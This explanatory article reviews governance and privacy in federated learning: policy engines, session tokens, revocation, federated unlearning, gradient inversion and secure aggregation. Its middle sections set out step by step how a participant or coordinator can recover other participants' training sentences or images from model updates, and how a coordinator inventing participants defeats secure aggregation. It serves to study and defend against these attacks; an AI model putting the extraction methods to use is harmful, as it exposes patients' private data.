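Zhang and colleagues sent the policy engine 47 test requests and compared its decisions with the expected ones. Of these, 28 covered ordinary use of the rules, such as an observer asking to train. The other 19 were attempts to get around them:

| What the faulty request does | Tests |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a required attribute | 6 |
| Gives a value in the wrong format | 3 |
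| Gives the same attribute more than once | 3 |
| Puts an attribute in the wrong category | 2 |
| Writes a value in an unusual form | 2 |
| Arrives at the edge of a time limit | 2 |
| Inserts an extra attribute | 1 |

All 47 decisions were as expected. The tests show that the engine applies the written rules correctly, but they don't cover stolen certificates, an attack on the server or a wrong date in the records.

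The team also installed the platform at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but had not yet trained a model across them because some approvals were still pending. Instead, it simulated a federation with 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres. The models predicted iron deficiency and were scored by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that the centres trained alone averaged 0.845, while federated training reached 0.872, the same as training on pooled data.

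Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing the rules does not make the model less accurate. Their experiment offers limited support for this because it compares training methods, not runs with and without the checks. Checks that admit every hospital leave the average unchanged. Any loss of accuracy would appear when a hospital with unusual patients drops out halfway, and the paper reports no such run.

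A live trial followed within months, reported in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026). It used FLA³ to train a small classifier across Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant in the UK. Compared with each site training alone, federated training with an averaging method that adapts to each site raised ROC-AUC from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 in the UK. If a site tries to send parameters outside its assigned time window, the policy engine blocks the transfer before anything crosses the network and logs the time and the rule. The researchers say neither institution could have taken part without such controls. They did not run privacy attacks, and neither FLA³ paper reports how long a policy check takes.

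### Signed tokens for one session

The second design moves most of the decision to before training. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) compares admission to a passport, which gets a participant into a session. Each organisation's internal permissions are more like a badge, which determines what its staff may do once inside.

During setup, the organisations agree on roles and limits. When enough of them have approved, the session receives an identifier. Hospital B's administrator then issues a token to each of B's users or programs that needs one. The token lists the session, the hospital, the holder, an expiry time and the permitted operations, such as fetching the model or submitting an update. It can also limit the hours or the number of rounds. It contains a fingerprint of the holder's public key, and B signs the token with its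 own key.

When B's training program wants to submit an update, it sends the token along with a new signature made with the holder's private key. This signature covers the type of request, the session, the time, a one-off number and a hash of the update. A gateway in front of the coordinator then takes four steps:

1. It checks B's signature on the token and the token's expiry time.
2. It checks that the token covers this operation in this session and that the request respects any other limits.
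3. It checks that the holder's signature matches the key fingerprint in the token, belongs to this request and is recent.
4. It records the decision, with a reason code, the time, the session and hashes of the token and the request.

A refusal blocks that one request and leaves the session running for everyone else.

The second signature makes a stolen token useless without the private key. It also prevents an attacker from attaching a different update to a copied request, because the hash would no longer match. However, the gateway can recognise an exact copy that arrives within the permitted time only if it keeps a record of recent requests, which the design makes optional.

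B's administrator sets the token's expiry time, and the gateway accepts it without checking B's ethics approval, so a wrong date can give B access for too long. Fenoglio and Treleaven assume that organisations are honest but make mistakes, and the logs would help to find such a mistake afterwards. The prototype stores these logs as ordinary structured text, but the paper suggests that a project could use a tamper-evident log instead.

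The tests were small and used a prototype running in containers, with Flower as the training framework and images of handwritten digits in place of medical data. The gateway accepted valid requests. It refused a request for an operation that the token did not list, and one in which the holder's signature was invalid or outdated. Across 1,000 requests on a single 24-core machine, the median check took 0.26 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures. This is negligible next to a round of training, but the figure leaves out the time to write the log to disk, and the tests did not measure the gateway under simultaneous load.

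### Ending access early

The two designs differ most when an approval ends before its planned date. Suppose B's ethics committee suspends its approval on 10 June, and B holds a token that is valid until 30 June. In FLA³, staff change B's membership record and the coordinator excludes B from the next round. In the token-based design, the token stays valid for another 20 days. The coordinator could end the session, but this would also stop A and C. It could also stop accepting B's signing key, but this would invalidate every token B has issued, including those for other studies.

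The paper on session admission leaves revocation during a session unsolved. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026) explain the difficulty in *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)*, which describes the broader design the tokens come from. A gateway that relies only on the token and a few stored public keys needs no live connection to a policy service, and any other organisation with the same keys can repeat the check and get the same answer. To cancel one token early, the project would have to send every gateway a list of cancelled tokens and keep it up to date, making the gateways less independent. Fenoglio and Treleaven leave this problem for future work.

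Shorter-lived tokens are a workable compromise. If B's tokens last one day, a suspended hospital can continue for at most a day, provided its administrator stops issuing new ones. But someone then has to renew the tokens daily, and a missed renewal locks out a hospital that is still approved.

Tokens also cannot express every rule about time. *Federated Computing as Code* gives the example of a hospital that permits training on one dataset, for one study, between two dates and during approved hours. A gateway with a clock can check all of this, but not a rule such as "after X, Y must happen within 24 hours", which depends on earlier events. The hospital's own systems have to enforce such rules and check whether individual patients have consented.

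### Capability packages and manual approval

A third proposal, by staff from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Flower and several research institutes, tries to connect the permission to evidence. In *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025), a researcher first collects whatever evidence the data's owner requires, such as signatures from named people. A policy engine verifies the evidence and issues a capability package, which permits a particular operation. The researcher presents the package to a "guardian", the environment that holds the data. The guardian checks only that the right policy issued the package.

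In one of the blueprint's examples, a hospital allows only training algorithms it has already assessed and requires at least one other institution to take part. A trusted third party reads the research proposal, while software checks the algorithm and the number of participants. The researcher then attaches the same package to every training request.

A package resembles a session token because in both cases the gate verifies a decision that somebody made earlier. The blueprint adds a step, since the engine requires evidence before it issues a package. A hospital could require a signed statement from its ethics committee instead of relying on a date typed by an administrator. The hospital can also change its policy without reconfiguring the guardian. The new policy affects new packages, but the examples do not cover packages that researchers already hold. If those stay valid, early withdrawal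 is as difficult as it is with tokens.

Kassem and colleagues also want several organisations to keep copies of the policy engine's log on a distributed ledger, so that no single operator can rewrite it. The engine would run in TEEs to keep the evidence confidential. This design would protect against an insider at the coordinator better than FLA³'s central log does, but the system would be much more complicated. The blueprint describes an architecture and includes no test results.

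FL-Net, a platform for hospitals, relies more on human review. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes how each site reviews every training request, including the variables and software it would use, and can exclude individual patients. A hospital can therefore leave out a patient who has withdrawn consent, which checking only the hospital's own approval would miss. By default, at least three sites must agree before training can start. The platform then fixes and records the list of participating sites, while each site keeps its own log of how the run used its data. This review happens before the run, so it doesn't replace FLA³'s check in every round. Süwer and colleagues tested training with up to 50 simulated sites on one shared server, and plan to deploy FL-Net at ten hospitals in nine countries.

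### What slows projects down

These designs enforce existing approvals but don't speed up obtaining them, which is often the slower part, as FLA³'s postponed training shows. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) draws on five projects, including training across US national laboratories and a Canadian network for brain research. It reports that agreements and approvals often determine the schedule in regulated fields, and that federations fail most often because people and institutions don't coordinate. Access to data can depend more on personal relationships than on written policy.

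They advise replacing one-off manual approvals with reusable procedures based on evidence, and planning how participants leave as well as how they join. They also divide security into three questions: who can connect, what can move between sites, and where the computation can run. FLA³ and the session gateway mainly control who can connect. An admitted hospital can still send an update that damages the model, and both papers leave that problem to other defences.

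Software needs approval, just as people do. Sites duplicate work if each one reviews every training program itself, but a single central reviewer becomes a bottleneck that everyone has to trust. Kotevska and colleagues prefer a system in which reviewers sign the programs they have checked, and each site decides which reviewers to trust. The field still lacks shared standards for these signatures and for the policies that would use them, so a hospital that joins two federations may have to express the same rule in two ways.

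### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a hospital's access blocks its future requests. It does not delete copies of the model that the hospital has already downloaded or updates that the coordinator has stored, and it does not remove the hospital's earlier contributions from the shared model.

Whether the project must remove those contributions depends on why the access ended. Hospital B's approval was still valid when it sent its update in round 40, so the project may be able to keep that update. But if a patient withdraws consent, or if B leaves and asks for its influence to be removed, the project may have to change the model itself.

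Removing B's contribution would be easy after a single round. The three updates of 4, 7 and 9 moved the parameter from 100 to 106.67, and without B it would have moved to 106.5. A coordinator that kept the separate updates could make the correction. But in the next round, A and C start from 106.67 and compute different updates than they would have from 106.5. After 40 rounds, B has influenced every later update from the other hospitals, and subtracting B's own updates no longer gives the model that A and C would have trained without it. Nguyen and Pham (2026) call this influence path-dependent in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* and note that contributions during critical periods of training can have especially lasting effects.

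The most reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch without B's data, which takes time and requires the remaining hospitals to be available. Federated unlearning tries to reach a similar result with less work. Nguyen and Pham's method retrains for a few rounds with a selected group of the remaining participants, using summaries of everyone's updates collected during the original training. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) stores selected past updates to reconstruct the model and adds noise to hide what remains. It was up to two to three times faster than full retraining. Both methods must collect information about updates before anyone asks to leave, and a store of past updates gives a curious coordinator more to study.

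Some removals are also harder than others. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods with a retrained model on medical imaging tasks. The requests were to remove a hospital, a class of data or a single patient. The difficulty of the request mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that kept the model useful were indistinguishable on the easy removals that most research uses, and differed only on hard ones. A method chosen because it did well on an easy benchmark could therefore perform poorly when a hospital leaves the project.

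The hospital that leaves then has to check whether its data's influence was removed from the model. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that this is difficult for both participants and coordinators, because a model can retain traces of its training data in compressed form. A signed log could show the hospital that the coordinator ran an unlearning program on a certain date, but the hospital would need separate tests of the model to judge how much influence its data still has.

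## Recovering other participants' text from the shared model

Mutual TLS protects messages only in transit, so the coordinator can read hospital B's update, and hospital A can read a model that B helped to train. Both are allowed to do so. Certificates, role checks and session tokens control who receives the updates and models, but not what a recipient later calculates from them on its own computers, where the other hospitals can't see the logs.

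One such calculation is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from an update or an aggregate. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues used it from hospital A's position to recover whole sentences that other participants had trained on (*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, 2026). Two months earlier, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi had used it from the coordinator's position to recover images (*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, 2026).

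### How an update reveals training data

To train a model, a computer measures the error in the model's predictions and calculates how that error would change if each parameter were slightly higher. These values, one for each parameter, make up the gradient. In the simplest form of training, the update is the gradient multiplied by a small constant, the learning rate, with the sign reversed so that the error goes down. Anyone who knows the learning rate can convert such an update back into a gradient.

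Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient inversion in 2019, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes their method. The attacker starts with a random guess at the training record, such as an image of random noise, and uses a copy of the model to compute the gradient the guess would produce. The attacker then adjusts the guess over thousands of steps to bring its gradient closer to the real one. If this works, the noise gradually turns into the original image. Text is harder to recover this way because slightly wrong pixels hardly affect an image, while a guess that falls between two words doesn't correspond to any word.

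An attacker can recover data more directly from some models. Suppose a patient record consists of the numbers 3 and 5. A neuron, the basic unit of the model, multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. If the error rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the total, the gradient is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first weight, 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the second, and 0.2 for the bias. The attacker divides the two weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover exactly 3 and 5.

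Combining records makes recovery harder. If a second record, 7 and 1, passes through the same neuron with the same effect on the error, the gradients add up to 2, 1.2 and 0.4. Division now gives 5 and 3, which matches neither patient. The two 2026 attacks identify some of the records, subtract their contributions and look again at what remains.

### Isolating the other participants' contribution

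In the text experiment, the attacker is one of the participants fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on specialised text) and follows the protocol throughout.

The difference between the models it receives in two successive rounds, divided by the learning rate, gives the attacker the average gradient G of all c participants. The attacker also knows its own gradient, G_A, so it can calculate the average for everyone else:

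R = (c · G − G_A) / (c − 1).

For hospital A in the three-hospital example, this gives (20 − 4) / 2 = 8. If the model had only one parameter, A could learn nothing more. But a language model has millions of parameters, and each sentence changes them in its own pattern.

Secure aggregation would not prevent this, since the attacker needs only the aggregate.

### Guessing, checking and subtracting

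The attack then searches the remaining average for sentences. It works with tokens, the words and parts of words into which a language model divides text, and repeats four steps:

1. **List the tokens.** Pythia, one of the models in the experiment, has a table with a row of parameters for each token it can read. Only the rows for tokens in the training text have a gradient other than zero, so the table shows which tokens the other participants used. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
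2. **Propose sentences.** The attacker builds sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, and keeps the most promising beginnings. The score for each new token depends on how well the gradient supports it at that point and how natural it sounds to the language model.
3. **Check them.** For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced and looks for it in the average. If the sentence is real, the contributions of its tokens should all be present at the same strength. The attacker accepts a candidate only if at least three different tokens agree, including one near the end.
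4. **Subtract.** The attacker removes the contributions of all accepted sentences and returns to the first step with the remainder. It stops when a pass finds nothing new.

The check is essential because the attacker has no originals to compare with, and subtracting an invented sentence would distort the remainder and make later guesses worse. The gradient evidence in the second step is equally important. When Shrikanth and colleagues left it out, recovery in their main test fell from 100 sentences to none. When they instead left out the language model's estimate of how natural the text sounds, recovery fell to 48.

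### How much text the attack recovered

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the open language models Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, whose names give their approximate parameter counts. The private texts were movie reviews, emails from the energy company Enron and medical writing from PubMed. In the main test, four other participants trained Pythia-160M on 32 texts each, none longer than 16 tokens (about a dozen words).

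| Texts in the average (Pythia-160M) | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| 128 movie-review sentences, first pass | 51 |
| The same 128 sentences, after all passes | 100 |
| 128 PubMed texts | 117 |
| 128 Enron texts | 123 |
| 512 movie-review sentences of up to 8 tokens | 41% to 43% |
| 512 movie-review sentences of up to 16 tokens | 42, or 8% |

The first two rows show how much the subtraction contributes. Seven further passes found another 49 sentences in the same average, and none of the 100 was false. The attack reproduced names, phone numbers, a street address and a remark about a doctor's appointment from the Enron emails. It ran on a single data-centre GPU, taking about a minute at most for averages of 32 short texts and 11 to 19 minutes for averages of 64.

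Earlier attacks on text break down when the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Pythia-160M has a hidden dimension of 768, and the main test uses 2,048 tokens. The paper's main result is 80.2% exact recovery from averages over up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, and recovery was higher for some smaller averages.

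Three earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, even with few tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they were designed for a coordinator who sees each update separately. The strongest of them, DAGER, also cannot detect the last token of a text, and exact-match scoring counts a sentence missing only that token as a failure. However, the new attack also scored higher on partial matches in almost every setting, so its advantage doesn't come only from the scoring method.

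### Where the attack fails

Recovery falls towards zero as more sentences are averaged together. The number of participants hardly matters in itself. A set of 512 sentences was about equally hard to recover whether many participants contributed a few each or four participants contributed many.

The attack is less reliable on longer texts. With 32 Enron texts, it recovered everything up to a limit of 48 tokens, but far less at 96. Only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct at a limit of 64 tokens, and two thirds at 96. The 100% precision reported in the paper's abstract holds for the short texts. With longer ones, the attacker would have a list of real and invented sentences and no further test to separate them.

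The attack also depends on how the model is built. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In Pythia and GPT-J, both parts work on the same input at once, a design known as parallel-residual. The attacker can therefore calculate how the first feed-forward part processed a token without knowing the surrounding words. In the more common sequential design, the feed-forward part receives the output of the attention part, which depends on those words.

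A reduced version of the attack works poorly on sequential models. Against GPT-2, it recovered 38 of the 672 texts in the three smaller settings and accepted 19 false ones. With 512 texts, it accepted none. It recovered seven of 32 sentences from Mistral-7B, a larger sequential model.

A coordinator can also defend against the attack by using FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change before applying it to the model. This reduced recovery to zero, but Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

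### Clipping and noise

Clipping, which scales down any update that is too large, did not help. The attack still recovered 100 of the 128 sentences. This is probably because clipping scales a participant's whole contribution by the same factor, and the attacker already estimates the strength of each sentence.

Adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested. However, the paper does not report how well the model performed after training with that noise, so a hospital can't tell how much performance it would lose. The paper also doesn't give a value of ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy. The result shows that this attack failed but doesn't guarantee protection against others.

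*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing noise against only one attack can overstate the protection it gives. The attacker is a coordinator who sees one participant's gradient from Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters. On a single 16-token text, the DAGER attack scored 93.7% for matching tokens without noise and zero with noise of standard deviation 0.00001. The new attack, TIGER, scored 97.4% at that same noise level and 71.1% at 0.001. With eight texts in the gradient, TIGER scored 19.4% at 0.001.

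DAGER tests whether each token fits the gradient almost exactly, so noise can make it reject tokens that were in the participant's text. TIGER looks for the closest fit instead. Shrikanth and colleagues' check also requires close matches, so a more tolerant version might also work despite some noise.

Kalikman and colleagues also measured how noise affected the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, and it approached random guessing at 1. They did not run their attack with noise above 0.001. A project might therefore be able to add ten times that much noise with little loss of accuracy, but their experiment doesn't show how much text would remain recoverable.

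Noise that the coordinator adds to the aggregate can hinder hospital A's attack but not the coordinator's own, which works on the clean updates.

### Images from a single update

The coordinator has an easier task than hospital A because it receives each update before averaging. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi uses the division from the example with 3 and 5. In their network, a first-layer neuron is inactive for some images, and those images add nothing to its gradient. If only one image in a batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that image exactly.

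The attacker subtracts the image's contribution from the whole gradient. A neuron that two images had activated may now have only one left, which the attacker can recover in turn. As in the text attack, the attacker can check a candidate against the gradient to see whether it is real. The method resembles how certain error-correcting codes restore lost data piece by piece. In one batch of 256 images, five rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, a total of 61, before the process stalled.

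A passive coordinator, who changes nothing and only studies the update, recovered these shares of a batch:

| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion-sensor data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper summarises its passive results as 94% to 100% recovery at batch sizes up to 128, which is true of ImageNet but not of every dataset in the table. The attack recovers unusual images first, because they activate neurons that the other images don't. The same might be true of hospital data, which would put patients with atypical scans at greater risk, but the experiment used no medical images.

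A coordinator can recover more data by tampering with the model than by attacking passively. One attacker changed the biases so that fewer images activated each neuron, and recovered 98% of ImageNet images in batches of 300 without any sample data. A coordinator who is curious but unwilling to alter the model is limited to the passive attack.

### How close the experiments are to real projects

The attacker's position in the text experiment is realistic because any participant in ordinary federated fine-tuning receives successive versions of the model. Recovery did not change across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local training steps. The amount of text is less realistic because a hospital with thousands of patient letters would normally train on far more than 32 snippets per round, and a single letter can easily exceed 96 tokens. In cross-device training, a round may combine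 updates from thousands of phones. The most exposed project would be a small consortium whose members each contribute a few short texts per round to a parallel-residual model. The experiment also used public research data, so nobody has yet shown the attack against a working federation.

The image experiment is less realistic. The network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and each participant took a single training step. The tests of the passive attack used random first-layer weights, as at the start of training, although the abstract describes the attack as one on an honestly trained network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave two common situations to future work: participants who take several steps before reporting back, and networks that begin with convolutional layers, which scan an image in small patches.

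In tests on modern image models, however, the guess-and-adjust method mostly failed. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* applied it under conditions that favour the attacker, with one image per update and known labels. Of five current ImageNet models, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture. The attack recovered nothing from three object detectors under their normal training settings. Design details made a large difference. In ResNet18, an older model, the order of operations inside each block determined whether the attack worked.

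These findings are compatible with the coordinator's success, because the study does not cover attacks that recover data by division. It also leaves out text and attackers who have learned in advance what the private images are likely to look like. The study therefore offers some reassurance to a hospital that trains one of the tested image models, but not to one that fine-tunes a language model.

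The text attack also assumes that participants train every parameter of the model, but many projects now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Each update therefore contains less information. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that LoRA alone does not prevent a coordinator from reconstructing images. Their coordinator prescribes a model with extra trainable parameters that record where each patch of an image belongs, which makes reconstruction easier. They still call this coordinator honest-but-curious because the participants know the design and it improves the model, but a hospital that accepts the design may not realise that it also helps an attacker. Most of their tests used one image per update.

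### Whether updates count as personal data

If someone can extract a patient's details from an update, data protection law may apply to the update as well as to the hospital's own database. The European Union report leaves this to a case-by-case assessment. When the organisation responsible for the data designs the system, it has to ask whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the gradients or model parameters that the participants exchange, and it should provide safeguards if so.

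The report warns against assuming that updates are anonymous, but it also describes reconstruction as difficult, often impossible, and likely to succeed for only part of the training data. It dates from 2025, before the two experiments, and is a technical description that does not set out the official policy of the EU's data protection supervisor. Given the names and phone numbers recovered from the Enron emails, the answer would be yes for a project that trained under the same conditions, but it remains open for a different model or a much larger average.

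It asks for a separate assessment of the finished model, which can also retain personal data. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit makes the same distinction in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), which tells organisations to consider attackers who see gradients, a single participant's update or changes in the model over time. Hospital A's attack uses the last of these, since it compares two successive models, and an assessment of the coordinator alone would miss it.

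In autumn 2022, the Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, advised a project on decentralised AI in healthcare, according to its *First regulatory sandbox pilot*. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* lists the partners as Sahlgrenska University Hospital and the regional authority Region Halland. They wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, IMY concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess the specific risks.

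The Swedish models used tables of patient data, so the hospitals could not have judged how exposed they were from the text attack or the tests on modern image models. The closest evidence is the coordinator's attack on tables of motion-sensor readings, which recovered every record in a batch of 64 and just under half of those in a batch of 128.

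## Secure aggregation in Google's earlier keyboard training

A coordinator that receives each update separately is in a good position to attempt gradient inversion, but it needs only the sum of the updates to train the model. Secure aggregation reveals only that sum to the coordinator.

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed such a protocol for phones, using keyboards that predict the next word as their example. Phones make the task harder because they can't contact each other directly or check each other's identities, their owners may pay for mobile data, and any of them can drop out at any moment. Google used the protocol in its earlier system for training on Android devices and later deployed a successor called Willow, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues,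 2026).

### Masks that cancel

Before sending its update, each participant agrees on a secret random number, or mask, with every other participant. One member of each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A and B agree on 5, A and C on −2, and B and C on 3. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask:

- A sends 4 + 5 − 2 = 7.
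- B sends 7 − 5 + 3 = 5.
- C sends 9 + 2 − 3 = 8.

The coordinator adds 7, 5 and 8 to get 20, which is also the sum of the real updates, 4, 7 and 9.

With masks this small, a message would still reveal roughly how large the update is. In the real protocol, everyone therefore divides by the same number R, which is larger than any possible total, and keeps only the remainder. With R = 100, −2 becomes 98, and each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. A message of 7 is then equally likely whatever the update is.

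Hospitals A and B can agree on a mask through the coordinator without revealing it, using the same Diffie-Hellman exchange as TLS. A real update may contain millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. The hospitals therefore use their shared secret to seed a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. Both hospitals get the same sequence because they use the same seed.

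### When a participant drops out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the coordinator receives only 7 and 5. These add up to 12 instead of 11, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel.

If the coordinator asked A and B for those two masks, B might drop out before answering. The coordinator would then have to start another recovery for B, and with thousands of phones this could go on for a very long time. To avoid this, Bonawitz and colleagues use secret sharing. Each participant splits its private mask key into shares in advance and gives one to every other participant. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

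Suppose C's key is 6 and the threshold is two. C picks a straight line with height 6 at position 0 and a random slope, say 4. It gives A the height at position 1, which is 10, and B the height at position 2, which is 14. Together, A and B can draw the line and read off the key at position 0. A alone has only one point, and a line through that point could have any height at position 0. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines, and the real scheme again works with remainders.

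When C drops out, A and B send their shares to the coordinator. The coordinator rebuilds C's key, uses it to recompute the masks −2 and 3, and subtracts their sum, 1, from 12 to get the correct total of 11.

However, C may only have been slow. If its message of 8 arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt C's key, the coordinator can remove both masks and read the 9. A dishonest coordinator could do this on purpose by claiming that C had dropped out.

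Each participant therefore adds a second, personal mask. If A, B and C choose 10, 20 and 30, they send 17, 25 and 38, which add up to 80. Each also splits the seed of its personal mask into shares. If C's update arrives in time, the others reveal their shares of its personal seed. If it doesn't, they reveal their shares of its mask key. An honest participant never reveals both. When all three updates arrive, the coordinator subtracts the personal masks, 60 in total, and gets 20. If C's 38 arrives too late, the coordinator can remove the masks C shares with A and B, but this leaves 39, in which C's personal mask of 30 still hides its update of 9.

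### The five rounds and their guarantee

The full protocol takes five rounds of messages:

1. Each participant sends the coordinator two public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other participants. The coordinator passes them on.
2. Each participant splits its mask key and personal seed into shares, encrypts them for the other participants and sends them through the coordinator.
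3. Each participant sends its masked update.
4. The coordinator announces whose updates have arrived. The remaining participants sign this list and check each other's signatures.
5. They send the appropriate shares, and the coordinator removes the masks from the total.

The fourth round matters only if the coordinator might lie. Without it, the coordinator could tell some participants that C had dropped out and others that C's update had arrived, then collect both kinds of share.

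Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the coordinator learns nothing about honest participants' updates except their sum, even if it colludes with a limited number of other participants. With 900 phones and a coordinator acting alone, the threshold must be at least 451. If up to 299 phones might collude with the coordinator, the threshold must be at least 601. The sum then includes updates from at least 302 honest phones, and the round can still finish if up to 299 phones drop out.

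The proof assumes that nobody can break the key exchange, the pseudorandom generator or the encryption. To cover a coordinator that sends false messages, the proof also requires authenticated identities and treats the hash function as ideal. It doesn't guarantee a correct total. Because the masks hide every update, a participant could double its own without anyone noticing.

### Invented hospitals

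Secure aggregation hides an update among other updates, so the other participants have to be real. Suppose the coordinator invents hospitals A and B and runs both. Hospital C agrees on masks with them and sends its masked update. The total is 20, and the coordinator knows that A and B contributed 4 and 7, so it subtracts 11 and learns that C's update is 9. It can also unmask C's update before computing the total, because it knows the masks that C shares with A and B and holds enough shares to rebuild C's personal mask.

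To prevent this, C must be able to check that the public keys it receives belong to real hospitals. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure, a trusted directory in which each participant registers its key. Hospitals could use certificates like those in FLARE, as long as the coordinator's operator doesn't also control the certificate authority.

Phones have no built-in way to recognise each other. As an alternative, the paper assumes that the coordinator passes on the public keys honestly at the start of the protocol, but a phone cannot check that it does.

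### Cost and the move to Willow

For 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. With 16,384 participants and about 17 million numbers, the factor is 1.98. Most of the increase comes from making each masked number long enough to hold the sum, which can take 26 bits for 1,024 participants. Keys and shares account for the rest, and they add proportionally more when the update is short. With 16,384 participants and only a million numbers, the factor rises to 3.62.

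Dropouts slow the coordinator because it has to regenerate the masks between each missing participant and all the remaining ones. In a prototype test with 1,000 participants and 100,000 numbers per update, the coordinator took about 5 seconds when nobody dropped out, 3 minutes when 10% did and almost 7 minutes when 30% did.

Phones also have to wait for each other. If ten become available every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first ones may have left by then. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a team at Google, describes a protocol in which each phone sends one message and can then leave.

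Each phone encrypts its update with a fresh key, then encrypts the key for a committee of helpers. In a toy version, where encrypting an update means adding the key to it, phones A, B and C choose the keys 30, 50 and 10. They send 34, 57 and 19, which the coordinator adds up to 110. The coordinator also adds the encrypted keys, which it cannot read, and the committee decrypts only their total, 90. Subtracting 90 from 110 gives 20, the sum of the updates. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model.

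The committee might consist of a hundred devices or a few servers, and more than half of its members have to be honest. If the coordinator might break the rules, a group of verifiers checks that it counted each contribution at most once. Most of the verifiers must also be honest. For an update of 100,000 numbers, a phone uploads just under 500 KB and takes up to 1.8 seconds to prove that it knows the key it encrypted. The coordinator needs up to 0.4 seconds to check each proof. Flamingo, an earlier protocol with a committee, takes about 2.5 milliseconds per participant, but it requires all participants to have registered identities and selects them in advance.

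In Willow, only the committee members and verifiers need registered identities. This suits phones that join at short notice, but it also lets the coordinator invent hospitals A and B again. The verifiers would see three separate contributions and approve the total. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest differential privacy to reduce the damage.

The coordinator can also leave out real participants. In an abstract published by IACR (2025), an association of cryptology researchers, the designers of a competing protocol, TACITA, criticize Willow more broadly for lacking "input soundness", a guarantee that the server cannot manipulate the encrypted inputs. *WillowFold*, by Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), including three of Willow's designers, keeps the committee but aims to reduce its work.

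### Homomorphic encryption

Willow relies on homomorphic encryption, but the committee decrypts only a total of keys. In a simpler design, hospitals encrypt their whole updates homomorphically and the coordinator adds them in encrypted form. The hospitals don't need pairwise masks, and if one drops out, the total doesn't include its update.

The protection then depends on who holds the decryption key:

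- **The coordinator.** It can decrypt each update, so the encryption doesn't protect the hospitals from it.
- **Every hospital.** The coordinator cannot read even the total, unless a hospital passes on the key.
- **A group, with each member holding part of the key.** The coordinator needs enough of them to cooperate. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that the encrypted updates are larger and that the group has to process data as long as the update itself. The group must also check what it is decrypting, since a dishonest coordinator could submit B's update alone.

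Estimates of the computing overhead vary widely. Zorz (2026) reported an overhead of up to 1,200% in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*. Yüksel (2026) summarises the doctoral research behind that figure in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*. Yüksel took 21,799 heart recordings from a public dataset, divided them among simulated hospitals in four ways, and measured the overhead of CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme.

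| How the data is divided | Overhead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 97.8% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 99.9% |
| Different patients, plus one participant with heart data on all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
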